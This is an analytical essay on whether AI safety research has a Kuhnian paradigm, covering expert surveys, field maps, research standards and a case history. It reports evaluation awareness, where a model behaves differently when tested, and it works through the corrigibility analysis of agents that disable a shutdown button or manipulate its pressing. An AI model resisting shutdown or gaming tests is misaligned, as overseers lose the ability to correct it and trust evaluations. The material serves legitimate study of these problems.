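Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds were academics. Only 9.3% were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. The safety researchers' average score on every statement is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them scored the statements. So the survey is much better evidence of how machine-learning researchers see AI safety than of what safety researchers believe.

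Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered all three questions, at least a fifth of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, but the answers to the first question alone would make the experts look far more united than they were.

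Field also asked how well people knew concepts from AI safety and ordinary machine learning. The four AI safety concepts included scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

| Concept | Where it comes from | Academics who had at most heard of it | All respondents who had at most heard of it |
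|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 63% | 58% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 44% | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 30% | 33% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 26% | 43% |

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. So most of them knew little about a concept that people in AI safety regard as basic. This is weak evidence that AI safety has a literature of its own, one of Kuhn's marks of a community, because many people in a discipline as large as machine learning don't know one another's specialties. About two in five respondents knew equally little about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning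 courses.

Field suggests that skeptics may doubt the risks because they don't know the safety literature. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that avoided existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed their views. This result doesn't support his explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because a short passage can't replace a literature.

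Field also concludes that experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain answers are correlated. For example, people who think the risks are overstated also tend to think we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. But answers can be correlated without respondents forming two camps, just as height and weight are correlated without people forming two distinct groups. Field would also have to show that respondents cluster at the two ends, with few in between.

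### Which research looks promising?

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed people more clearly inside the field. They work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment. About 125 alignment researchers took part, nearly all of whom saw a post about the survey on LessWrong. AE Studio offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Roughly 40% of the participants had been involved in the field for two years or more.

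These researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability, followed by prosaic approaches, having AI systems solve the problem, and finally theoretical work. They accurately predicted how the community would rank these directions, but were much worse at predicting some of its other opinions. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did, and they wrongly expected the community to regard alignment research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible.

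People who can predict their colleagues' rankings are probably in close contact, or at least read the same forum. They can see which research is popular from what others publish and praise, but they may have to infer opinions about timelines from whoever talks about them most. Neither finding shows that they would accept the same result as a solution. An average rating can also hide a division. If a few people think theory is essential and everyone else thinks it is useless, theory will get the same low average as if everyone had mild doubts.

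Survey respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that existing research covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and his colleagues take this as a reason to fund neglected approaches, which is also what their company does. The finding bears on Kuhn's account because normal science depends on confidence that a skilled researcher can solve the puzzles. But the survey's questions were only about the field as a whole, and respondents might have been confident about their own next experiment while doubting that all the experiments together would be enough.

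A year later, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) published *Expert Survey*, a more detailed survey that divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

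Respondents agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and least about how to build safety mechanisms, particularly in hardware and infrastructure. This fits the idea that evaluators share a craft while people trying to make systems safe do not. But very few people rated each area. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance, all the maximum of 5. If half of all experts would give it a 4 and half a 5, three chosen at random would still agree exactly a quarter of the time. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank.

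The design also makes it difficult to compare judgments across the field. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only areas they knew well, and each person rated about five of the 105 on average. This favors informed opinions, but it means that the ratings of interpretability, for example, come largely from people who know interpretability, and probably from many who work on it. Agreement about an area may therefore be agreement among its own specialists. Similarly, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but this may only mean that most researchers believe in their own work.

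Theory ranked low in both surveys, but the term covered different work in each. Berg and his colleagues included provably safe designs and corrigibility (making an AI system accept correction or shutdown). The theoretical areas at the bottom of O'Brien's list were about why neural networks learn as they do. A two-year test of tractability also counts against almost any theoretical work, even if everyone in the field expects it to produce useful results eventually.

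In a February 2026 poll of 59 leading figures in work on existential risk, only 15% put technical research among the three subfields that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth of 14, below advocacy and policy. Respondents' estimates of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. Some readers of the results objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views. One reader named five groups that care about existential risk but think about it differently: the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for theoretical work; campaigners for a pause in AI development; academic machine-learning researchers; people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact; and people at Anthropic. This is one insider's impression, but it is a list of schools, and averaging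 their answers would hide the differences between them.

### Maps of the field

Another way to look for shared commitments is to list what people are working on, as the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* does every year. For the 2025 edition, its compilers went through alignment papers, forum posts and a year of posts on X, and organized about 800 links by research agenda. They spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects, but the review's coverage is unusually broad. It also tries to record how each agenda is supposed to make AI safer (its "theory of change").

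Research varies considerably even within one area. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) has separate entries for testing particular capabilities (34 papers), autonomy (13), self-awareness and situational awareness (11), knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction (6) and progress toward AGI (5). Testing whether a model can help synthesize a nerve agent requires a chemist, while testing whether it knows it is a model may require a psychologist. Researchers may call both kinds of test "evals" without having learned from the same examples.

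The stated assumptions vary too. In steering, researchers change a language model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. The page *Inference-time* (2025) lists assumptions that must hold for steering to make AI safe, including that current language models are not very dangerous, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training does not produce a model that pursues goals of its own. A researcher who expects trained models to acquire such goals could accept every measurement in a steering paper and still deny that the paper made any progress on alignment.

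The compilers give the same list, word for word, for *Inoculation prompting* (2025), an agenda about a different technique: prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it won't generalize to worse misbehavior. The repeated wording suggests that the compilers assigned assumptions to a whole family of agendas rather than asking each group what it believed. The list helps readers see how the agendas could fail, but it can't show that the researchers share those assumptions or have even thought about them.

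The review also sorts agendas by the problem they might solve. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) does this with a list that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published in 2023. The compilers match 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only six to the problem that an agent with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. They call the list "noncanonical" and associate it with one "orthodox" view of the field, so by their account even the most obvious candidate for a common list of problems belongs to one school.

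Other maps divide the field differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Berkeley center that Stuart Russell founded, puts reinforcement learning from human feedback under teaching human values to models. Its author calls the scheme imperfect and probably biased toward familiar subjects. O'Brien and colleagues grouped their 105 areas into 20 categories. Rival maps prove little, since any science can be divided in several ways. But they do mean that we can't infer the number of schools from the number of agendas, which depends on how finely the mapmaker divides the subject. The researcher David D. Baek, for example, appears under both interpretability and the supervision of strong models by weaker ones, so counting by agenda would count him twice.

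### What a mixed group could endorse

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an attempt to set out priorities that a varied group of researchers could endorse, even though they disagree so much about approaches. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss it. The drafters had combined the International AI Safety Report with more than a dozen earlier lists of priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They revised the text over several rounds of comments and tried to include the topics and terminology that different groups suggested.

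A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, government institutes, universities and campaign groups. The document divides research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. The fourth is now a separate area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased.

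It is impressive that such different organizations agreed on a research agenda, and the drafters say they were encouraged by how far experts agreed on priorities. However, they reached this agreement partly by including everyone's suggestions, and it is easier to accept that somebody should study a problem than that your own problem matters less. The drafters also had to settle on a vocabulary. In a note to the glossary, they warn that authors use "non-equivalent definitions" and that the glossary's own definitions apply only to the report. They even had to define "alignment", which they say covers a system's behavior, goals and values, although the current emphasis tends to be on behavior.

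Kuhn remarked that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as solving it. A child who makes an attractive picture from some of the pieces of a jigsaw has not solved it, because a solution must use all the pieces, picture side up, without forcing them together. A list of research priorities gives researchers problems, but those problems are puzzles only if researchers also have rules for judging solutions.

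Some of the priorities in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* come close to having such rules. One is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that anyone can download, so that nobody can easily train it back in. Other researchers can test a proposed method by trying to retrain the model. They might disagree about how much effort an attacker would make, but they would all recognize a clear failure. The *Singapore Consensus* also describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt standard safeguards. Work on these subjects could be normal science even if work elsewhere in the field is not.

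Evaluation awareness, where a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently, is a harder problem. Apollo Research, a testing organization, found so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it decided its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The drafters recommend removing clues that give a test away, designing tests that are harder to game and watching for suspicious behavior. These can help, but a model that stops mentioning the test may still have noticed it. Researchers can therefore agree that this is one of their most urgent problems and still disagree about whether a new method has solved it.

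*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), another page of the *Shallow Review*, describes an agenda that looks more like small-scale normal science. Researchers use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, look for techniques that work better than current ones, and measure where they fail as the gap between the models grows. The compilers estimate that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people work on it full-time. Kuhn allowed for communities of fewer than 25 people, so the group is not too small to count as one. But any paradigm it has would be limited to that group, since the more than 100 people who contributed in Singapore could endorse the topic without ever using its methods.

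### Standards for judging research

Kuhn listed five values that scientists use to choose between theories:

- *accuracy*: a theory's predictions should agree with observations
- *consistency*: it should not contradict itself or other accepted theories
- *scope*: it should explain more than the facts it was designed for
- *simplicity*: it should bring order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected
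- *fruitfulness*: it should lead to new discoveries

He thought that scientists could share all five and still choose differently, because the values are imprecise and can conflict.

Navaie adds a sixth value for AI safety: a safety margin under worst-case uncertainty. He argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, whereas alignment researchers have to show what it will not do even under attack. Suppose one method reduces a chatbot's dangerous answers from 5% to 0.1% on a standard test, and another reduces them only to 1% but comes with strong evidence that no attacker can push the figure higher. The first is better by the usual standard of average performance, but someone who cares mainly about the safety margin may prefer the second.

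If everyone in AI safety judged work this way and other machine-learning researchers did not, the sixth value would help to mark out a community. Navaie's pilot study gives some idea of whether they do. He checked ten alignment papers for five practices:

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
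| Citing independent verification of the main claim | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Stating remaining risks or uncertainty | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting of results | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

Navaie was the only coder, so nobody knows whether another coder would have reached the same figures. He presents them as provisional and is working on a larger study in which two people will code at least 30 papers.

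The four papers (40%) that reported worst-case results were all about red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) or robustness to attack. None of the four papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback did so, nor did either of the two on mechanistic interpretability. The overall figure therefore depends on how many papers of each kind he included. Researchers who study attacks naturally report what happens under attack, and so do machine-learning researchers who study robustness with no particular interest in AI safety. On this evidence, the safety margin is a standard within certain specialties, not a value that alignment researchers in general apply to their papers.

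The zero for independent verification is hard to interpret because the measure misses any replication done after a paper was finished. The 90% for uncertainty is less impressive than it looks, as Navaie acknowledges, because a substantive discussion of limitations was enough to qualify. Large machine-learning conferences ask authors for such a discussion, so if this is a shared standard, AI safety may well have inherited it from machine learning.

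Navaie's other audit covered eight influential papers, including the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4. He scored each paper 0, 1 or 2 on eight principles from his proposed code of research standards. A second person independently scored three of the papers, and the two gave the same score in 83% of cases. Their weighted κ, which corrects for chance agreement and treats a one-point difference as less serious than a two-point difference, was 0.79 out of a possible 1. This is a rough estimate because it rests on only 24 pairs of scores. It also measures whether two people can apply Navaie's rules in the same way, not whether alignment researchers share standards.

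The scores themselves are more relevant. Navaie says that scores for independent verification and structured accounting of uncertainty were close to zero in all the groups of papers he audited. His table supports this for uncertainty, but for verification only the red-teaming papers scored zero. The papers on human feedback averaged 0.75, and the papers on interpretability and robustness averaged 1. Every group scored zero on two principles, uncertainty accounting and full reporting of failures, funding and conflicts of interest, and averaged exactly 1 on two others, matching claims to evidence and explaining what a result means for decisions. The groups were therefore alike on half of the principles. They may share some habits, including bad ones, but with eight papers and a three-point scale, the similarity could easily be a result of coarse scoring.

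### Why write a code?

Navaie's code would require researchers to register their plans in advance, report failed experiments, invite hostile replication and record what they don't know. The requirements would grow with the stakes, from mainly labeling conjectures as conjectures when exploring an idea to following the whole code when a company will use the results to justify releasing a model. Researchers could withhold dangerous details from the public if they recorded their reasons and, where possible, let vetted outsiders check the work.

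Navaie proposes the code because he considers existing practice inadequate. He expects laboratories to be reluctant to adopt it on their own, because they would pay for the extra work while competitors did not. So he suggests that conferences accept papers claiming to improve safety only if they meet much of the code, that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, and that regulators build similar requirements into codes of practice and procurement rules. In the kind of community Kuhn described, members would instead learn most of their standards during training and enforce them in ordinary arguments about one another's work.

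Kuhn also observed that fields without a paradigm have frequent, deep debates about legitimate methods and standards of solution, and that these debates define schools more than they produce agreement. Navaie's proposal fits that description, but mature fields write codes too. Medical journals began to require researchers to register clinical trials in advance long after doctors had learned to run them, because shared training had not stopped researchers from hiding unfavorable results. A written code may therefore mean that researchers lack a common standard, or that they have one and often fail to meet it.

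Researchers may also share standards that nobody has written down. Kuhn thought scientists could agree on which achievements to imitate without agreeing on rules that explained why those achievements were good. An experienced red-teamer may see at once that a colleague's attack is too weak to prove anything, although neither could say exactly how strong it should have been. Navaie's rubric would miss this kind of judgment because it counts only what a reader can verify from a paper and its accompanying materials.

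Referees' reports would be better evidence, because a referee has to decide whether a particular paper is good enough even if no code exists. Bundy learned that AI had no common standard by noticing how often the referees at his conference contradicted one another. The organizers of the IASEAI conference could count such disagreements in AI safety and check whether they are more common between referees from different parts of the field.

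## What a claim of a paradigm shift has to show

For Kuhn, a paradigm shift happens to a group of researchers, so anyone who claims one has to identify that group, by its training, reading and contacts, both before and after the change. If two surveys taken five years apart found that alignment researchers favored different kinds of work, the field would have changed, but not necessarily through a paradigm shift. The surveys might have reached different people, whose answers could differ even though no group had shifted.

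### Five conditions

Kuhn never drew up a checklist, but one can read five conditions into his account. Someone who claims a paradigm shift should be able to point to:

1. a *continuing community*, whose members, or people they trained, were there both before and after the change
2. an *earlier disciplinary matrix* that those members shared
3. *anomalies* that disturbed their work
4. a *new exemplar* that members adopted as a model for their own research
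5. some *loss of common measure* between the old work and the new

A continuing community can change its boundaries, as long as we can still trace it. In *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA*, Politi gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, after which specialists in electricity and in magnetism became a single community. The condition about anomalies is the most flexible, because Kuhn conceded in 1969 that a crisis usually, but not always, precedes a revolution. Anomalies are also not enough by themselves. Every theory fails to fit some facts, and if any misfit were a reason to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject all theories all the time. They give up a paradigm only when they have another to compare it with.

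A community can adopt a new exemplar that comes from outside it, before supporters have all the evidence and without convincing every member. Chemists adopted John Dalton's atomic theory this way. Dalton brought questions from physics and meteorology to chemistry, but chemists took up his way of working. They had been writing that the two oxides of carbon contained 56% and 72% oxygen by weight. After Dalton, they wrote that one weight of carbon combined with either 1.3 or 2.6 weights of oxygen, which made the 2:1 ratio obvious. Claude Berthollet never accepted the theory, and some of the evidence was against it. Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter, had measured a ratio of 1.47:1 for the oxides of copper, where Dalton's theory required 2:1. According to Kuhn, chemists needed almost another generation to bring their measurements into line with the theory.

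Kuhn calls the loss of common measure "incommensurability". Part of it is disagreement over which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it described gravitational attraction without explaining its cause. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped regarding the cause of gravity as a scientific question. Chemists who adopted Lavoisier's theory lost the phlogiston theory's explanation of why metals are so much alike.

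The other part concerns meaning, and *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn 1990) restricts it to terms for kinds of things, such as "planet". Two such kinds normally cannot share members unless one includes the other. All dogs are mammals, for example, but no dog is a cat. Ptolemy's followers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. Both kinds include Mars, but neither contains the other. So a Copernican who said that planets travel around the Sun was contradicting a Ptolemaic astronomer and also using "planet" for a different group of objects. People can learn both vocabularies, as bilingual speakers do, but they have to remember which one their listeners are using.

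The word "aligned" could change in this way. Suppose a group of researchers first calls a system aligned if it has the goals its designers intended, and later calls it aligned if it behaves well in a set of tests. A deceptive system that passes every test is aligned only in the later sense, and a system that has the intended goals but fails the tests through incompetence is aligned only in the earlier sense. This change in the group's usage would be evidence of a paradigm shift, but if two groups had always used the word differently, that would only be evidence that they were different schools.

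### How a minority view can become the majority

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 80 hold view A and 20 hold view B. Then 400 newcomers arrive, of whom 360 hold B and 40 hold A. B's share has now risen from 20% to 76% (380 of 500), although nobody has changed their mind. View A has even gained supporters, going from 80 to 120.

Two other histories would produce the same percentage. In one, nobody arrives or leaves, and 56 supporters of A convert to B. In the other, 70 of the original members retire, 56 from A and 14 from B, and 70 recruits who all support B replace them.

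| What happened | Supporters of A | Supporters of B | B's share | Original members who changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers arrived | 80 → 120 | 20 → 380 | 20% → 76% | 0 |
| Members converted | 80 → 24 | 20 → 76 | 20% → 76% | 56 |
| Recruits replaced retiring members | 80 → 24 | 20 → 76 | 20% → 76% | 0 |

Conversion is the clearest candidate for a paradigm shift, provided that A and B are ways of doing research and not just opinions. Replacement may be one too, since Kuhn accepted that a community sometimes needs a generation to change. He quoted Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, though he thought that most scientists can be persuaded in the end.

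The community may therefore have shifted even though nobody changed their mind, depending on who trained the new people and on what examples. If supporters of A trained them, and they then took up B because it solved problems their teachers were stuck on, the community shifted between generations. If they had all learned B elsewhere before they heard of A, B grew because people already trained in it joined the field. The difference matters for AI safety because the field attracts so many new people.

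### Changes that resemble a shift

One school outgrowing another, as B does when the newcomers arrive, is probably the easiest of these changes to mistake for a paradigm shift. A field's first common paradigm can also look like a shift, but when competing schools accept the same achievement as a model, the field as a whole has no earlier shared matrix to give up. A particular school might have had one, so its members could go through a shift when they abandon it, even though the field does not.

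Money and public attention can change a field's output quickly. If a large grantmaker starts paying for a certain kind of test, researchers may write more papers about that test without changing their view of what counts as a solution. But such motives don't rule out a shift, because Kuhn thought people adopt new paradigms for all sorts of reasons, including an innovator's reputation. His example was a paper by Lord Rayleigh on paradoxes in electrodynamics. The British Association rejected it as the work of a crank when it arrived without his name, then accepted it with profuse apologies after learning who had written it. In the grantmaker's case, one would want to know whether researchers kept using the test as a model after the money stopped.

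A harder case is a new specialty that branches off from an old one. In his 1990 address, Kuhn observed that science usually has more specialties after a revolution than before. Some split off from a parent, as many have from philosophy and medicine. Others form where two fields overlap, as molecular biology did. People often welcome this second kind as a reunification of the sciences, but the new specialty gradually acquires its own journals, professional society and university chairs. Kuhn had long compared revolutions to mutations, but he now thought speciation was a better comparison. In speciation, a population becomes reproductively isolated and develops into a separate species. Groups of researchers become isolated because their vocabularies diverge, and Kuhn suspected that this isolation helps each group solve its own problems.

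Kuhn thus came to associate branching with revolution, but philosophers disagree about whether a new branch counts as a revolution. Politi's example is virology, which began when some bacteriologists and biochemists realized that certain agents of disease were neither bacteria nor toxins. The philosopher K. Brad Wray treats this as specialization rather than revolution, since a revolution requires a community to replace its theory, and bacteriology carried on. Politi argues that it was a small revolution for the scientists who moved into virology, because they gave up the concepts and methods of their old field.

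Politi's view fits Kuhn's rule that a revolution belongs to a particular group, but it limits what one can claim from the appearance of a new specialty. If 30 AI safety researchers left a school and founded a specialty with new exemplars, those 30 might have gone through a paradigm shift while the school had not. If they had come from general machine learning and had never shared the school's matrix, the new specialty would not show that anyone in AI safety had shifted. It may also be too early to tell, since Kuhn noted that people recognize a speciation only some time afterwards and even then cannot date it.

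### Paradigms of AI and paradigms of AI safety

In 2018 Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist who had just attended a workshop on AI safety, warned that a paradigm change in AI could make much safety research irrelevant. He meant research on problems such as how to specify an agent's rewards or prevent unwanted side effects in systems somewhat more powerful than those of the time. Researchers often justified this work by saying its solutions would also help with far more powerful systems. Gauthier thought they were overlooking the possibility that engineers would build those systems differently.

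He compared them to city planners in the 1890s, when New York had more than 100,000 working horses. Manure and carcasses threatened public health, so people set up services to cart away the manure and factories to turn the carcasses into glue. Then cars replaced horses and made these solutions unnecessary. Other problems remained but needed new solutions. Cars run people over, as horses did, but airbags and stop lights bear little resemblance to earlier protections against runaway horses. Safety research could likewise address a problem that disappears, or solve a lasting problem in a way that works only for current systems.

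Gauthier expected several features of machine learning to be mostly obsolete within decades. They included the separation of training from use, reinforcement learning, and gradient-based learning, in which a program adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce its errors. Developers still rely on all three in 2026, but it is too early to test a forecast about decades. Colleagues replied that some safety work would carry over to new kinds of AI. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical parts but was not convinced about the rest.

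Gauthier used "paradigm" to mean the tools and procedures with which engineers build AI systems, and he said explicitly that this was not Kuhn's sense. A paradigm of AI safety would be the commitments that a community of safety researchers shares. Either kind can change without the other. When the technology changes, a researcher may switch from looking for images that fool a classifier to looking for prompts that fool a chatbot, but keep the same idea of a successful attack. Conversely, safety researchers could lose faith in behavioral tests and demand a different kind of evidence while companies went on building models as before.

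Engineers can also replace a technology without encountering an anomaly, as when cars replaced horses because they were faster and became cheaper. Competing designs, such as cars and trains, can also coexist more easily than competing theories of the same phenomenon. A new kind of AI could still cause a paradigm shift in AI safety if it produced results that safety researchers could not accommodate. But if it just made their work useless, as Gauthier feared, they might all leave for other fields, and no community would remain to adopt a new paradigm.

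### Looking for a shift in the records

The publication histories of individual researchers would distinguish those who converted to the new exemplar from newcomers to the field. One could take everyone active in a given year and check how many later modeled their research on the new exemplar. A change of topic would not be enough to count as conversion, since people often take up a second line of research without giving up the first. One would also need to know who trained the newcomers.

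Citations could add to this. If a community has shifted, its older members should stop citing the old exemplars as models. If newcomers have simply outnumbered them, the older members should cite much the same work as before, while the newcomers cite other work. If the community has branched, the two groups' reference lists should overlap less over time. Machine-learning papers go out of date quickly anyway, so one would have to compare the turnover in citations with that in a neighboring specialty.

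Changes in meaning are harder to detect. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with defining "element" in the seventeenth century, but Kuhn pointed out that Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist. Definitions of the term have stayed similar from Aristotle to modern textbooks, even though chemists changed how they used the concept. Comparing glossaries would miss this kind of change. It would be better to apply the criteria from old and new papers to the same AI systems and see whether the classifications differ.

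Syllabuses and textbooks show which solved problems students learn from, but a syllabus can change for reasons other than a paradigm shift, such as a course admitting students with less mathematics. One should also compare the original editions of textbooks, because Kuhn held that scientists rewrite them after every revolution and make earlier researchers look as if they had been working on today's problems. Researchers' memories can be just as misleading. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his theory, and in all of them he seems interested from early on in problems he took up only late in his work. Interviews with the founders of AI safety could have the same defect.

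Nobody seems to have put together records like these for AI safety. The closest example comes from human computation, the study of how to give people tasks that computers do badly. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) looked for a paradigm shift in all 250 papers from the field's main conference between 2013 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to represent each title as a point, with similar titles close together, and measured how far the average point moved from one year to the next. Since about 2018, the papers had drifted from managing online workers toward subjects such as how people and AI systems make decisions together. Because there was no sudden jump, the study concluded that no paradigm shift had occurred, though the field might be in crisis.

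Looking for a jump is probably a mistake. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a sudden switch in how a person sees a picture, but he also wrote that the members of a community convert a few at a time. Most of Lavoisier's contemporaries took up to a decade to decide that his theory fitted the facts better, and Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death. If a tenth of a community converted each year, the average title would drift gradually too. Oppenlaender and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can change their methods while studying the same topics, which their measure would miss. Because they did not follow individual authors, they can't tell whether existing researchers changed their work or new ones joined.

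### Are these conditions too strict?

One could object that the five conditions would disqualify many accepted revolutions. Politi quotes the philosopher Alexander Bird, who makes a similar complaint about Kuhn's model. Bird's example is James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953. The discovery surprised biologists but did not contradict their expectations. It did not arise from a crisis and required little or no revision of existing paradigms, yet it opened up major new fields.

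Politi answers that the revolution was the creation of molecular biology, for which the discovery was necessary but not sufficient. He says it was a revolution for the scientists who left other specialties to join it. As evidence of a crisis, he cites the geneticist Hermann Muller, who wrote in 1936 that geneticists could not analyze the gene any further, and who appealed to physicists and chemists for help. This is weak evidence, since Muller was one geneticist and wrote 17 years before the discovery. The argument that scientists who changed specialty also had to change their concepts and methods is stronger, and it does not depend on a crisis.

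The discovery of DNA's structure is no less important if it still fails the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most analysts believe science has had transformative developments of various kinds, whether or not they fit Kuhn's model. A revolution can meet the conditions without a full crisis, in a small community, and with some members holding out. The new paradigm also does not have to be better in every way at first. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's and did not lead directly to a better calendar.

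The conditions strictly require a traceable group that once shared a matrix and whose members, or the people they trained, took up a new exemplar. Without this, the imaginary field would have had a paradigm shift as soon as the 400 newcomers arrived, even if all 100 original members had kept working as before.

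## Case history: from agent foundations to machine-learning alignment

The strongest candidate for a paradigm shift across AI safety is the move from proving theorems about idealized agents to running experiments on trained neural networks. In 2015, some of the best-known work on alignment came from theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed in 2024 were less enthusiastic about theory than about any other kind of work. Looking closely at one problem from each side of this move helps in judging whether a community changed its paradigm.

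### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. MIRI announced corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The paper studies a simplified version of the problem, in which programmers can press a button to tell an agent to shut down.

Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to an agent, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it disables the button, it loses 1 but is certain to finish, so its expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore disable the button, even if it has no fear of death or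 ill will toward the programmers. It will do so whenever disabling the button reduces its utility by less than 3, which is the amount it expects to lose from a possible shutdown.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when the programmers press the button. If the reward is *c*, leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3*c*, which beats 9 only if *c* is more than about 6.67. But the agent might be able to make the programmers press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It would then get *c* for certain, which beats 7 + 0.3*c* if *c* is more than 10. So the reward has to lie between 6.67 and 10, and the range shrinks as the button gets easier to disable. If disabling it lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the reward has to be at least 9.67.

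A reward of exactly 10 works here, but the right figure changes as the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins the lottery can suddenly achieve much more by staying on, so it again has a reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, which adjusts the reward automatically. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> measure success at the normal task, *U*<sub>S</sub> measure how well the agent shuts down, and *a* be its first action. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction:

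$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

The correction makes up for whatever the agent loses by shutting down. In the example, an agent that leaves the button alone now expects 10 whether or not the programmers press it, while disabling the button still yields only 9.

This solves the original difficulty but creates others. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and adding a feature that stops the machines when the programmers press the button would lower its expected utility from 10 to 9.9. The agent therefore leaves the feature out. *U*<sub>S</sub> may assign a very low utility to runaway machinery, but the correction cancels the penalty.

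The agent can also gain by what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected value from just watching the coin is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. The correction would give the agent 10 on tails as well, so the agent would build the arm.

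Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that met five requirements. The agent should shut down when its programmers press a shutdown button, should neither prevent them from pressing it nor cause them to press it, should make sure that any agents it builds also obey the button, and should otherwise do its normal job. They knew of no function that met all five and called the problem wide open. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine, and thought researchers would probably end up with a quite different framework.

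### Learning what people want from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began with the more practical difficulty that people can often recognize good behavior they can't demonstrate or describe in a formula. For example, few people could write an equation for a good backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

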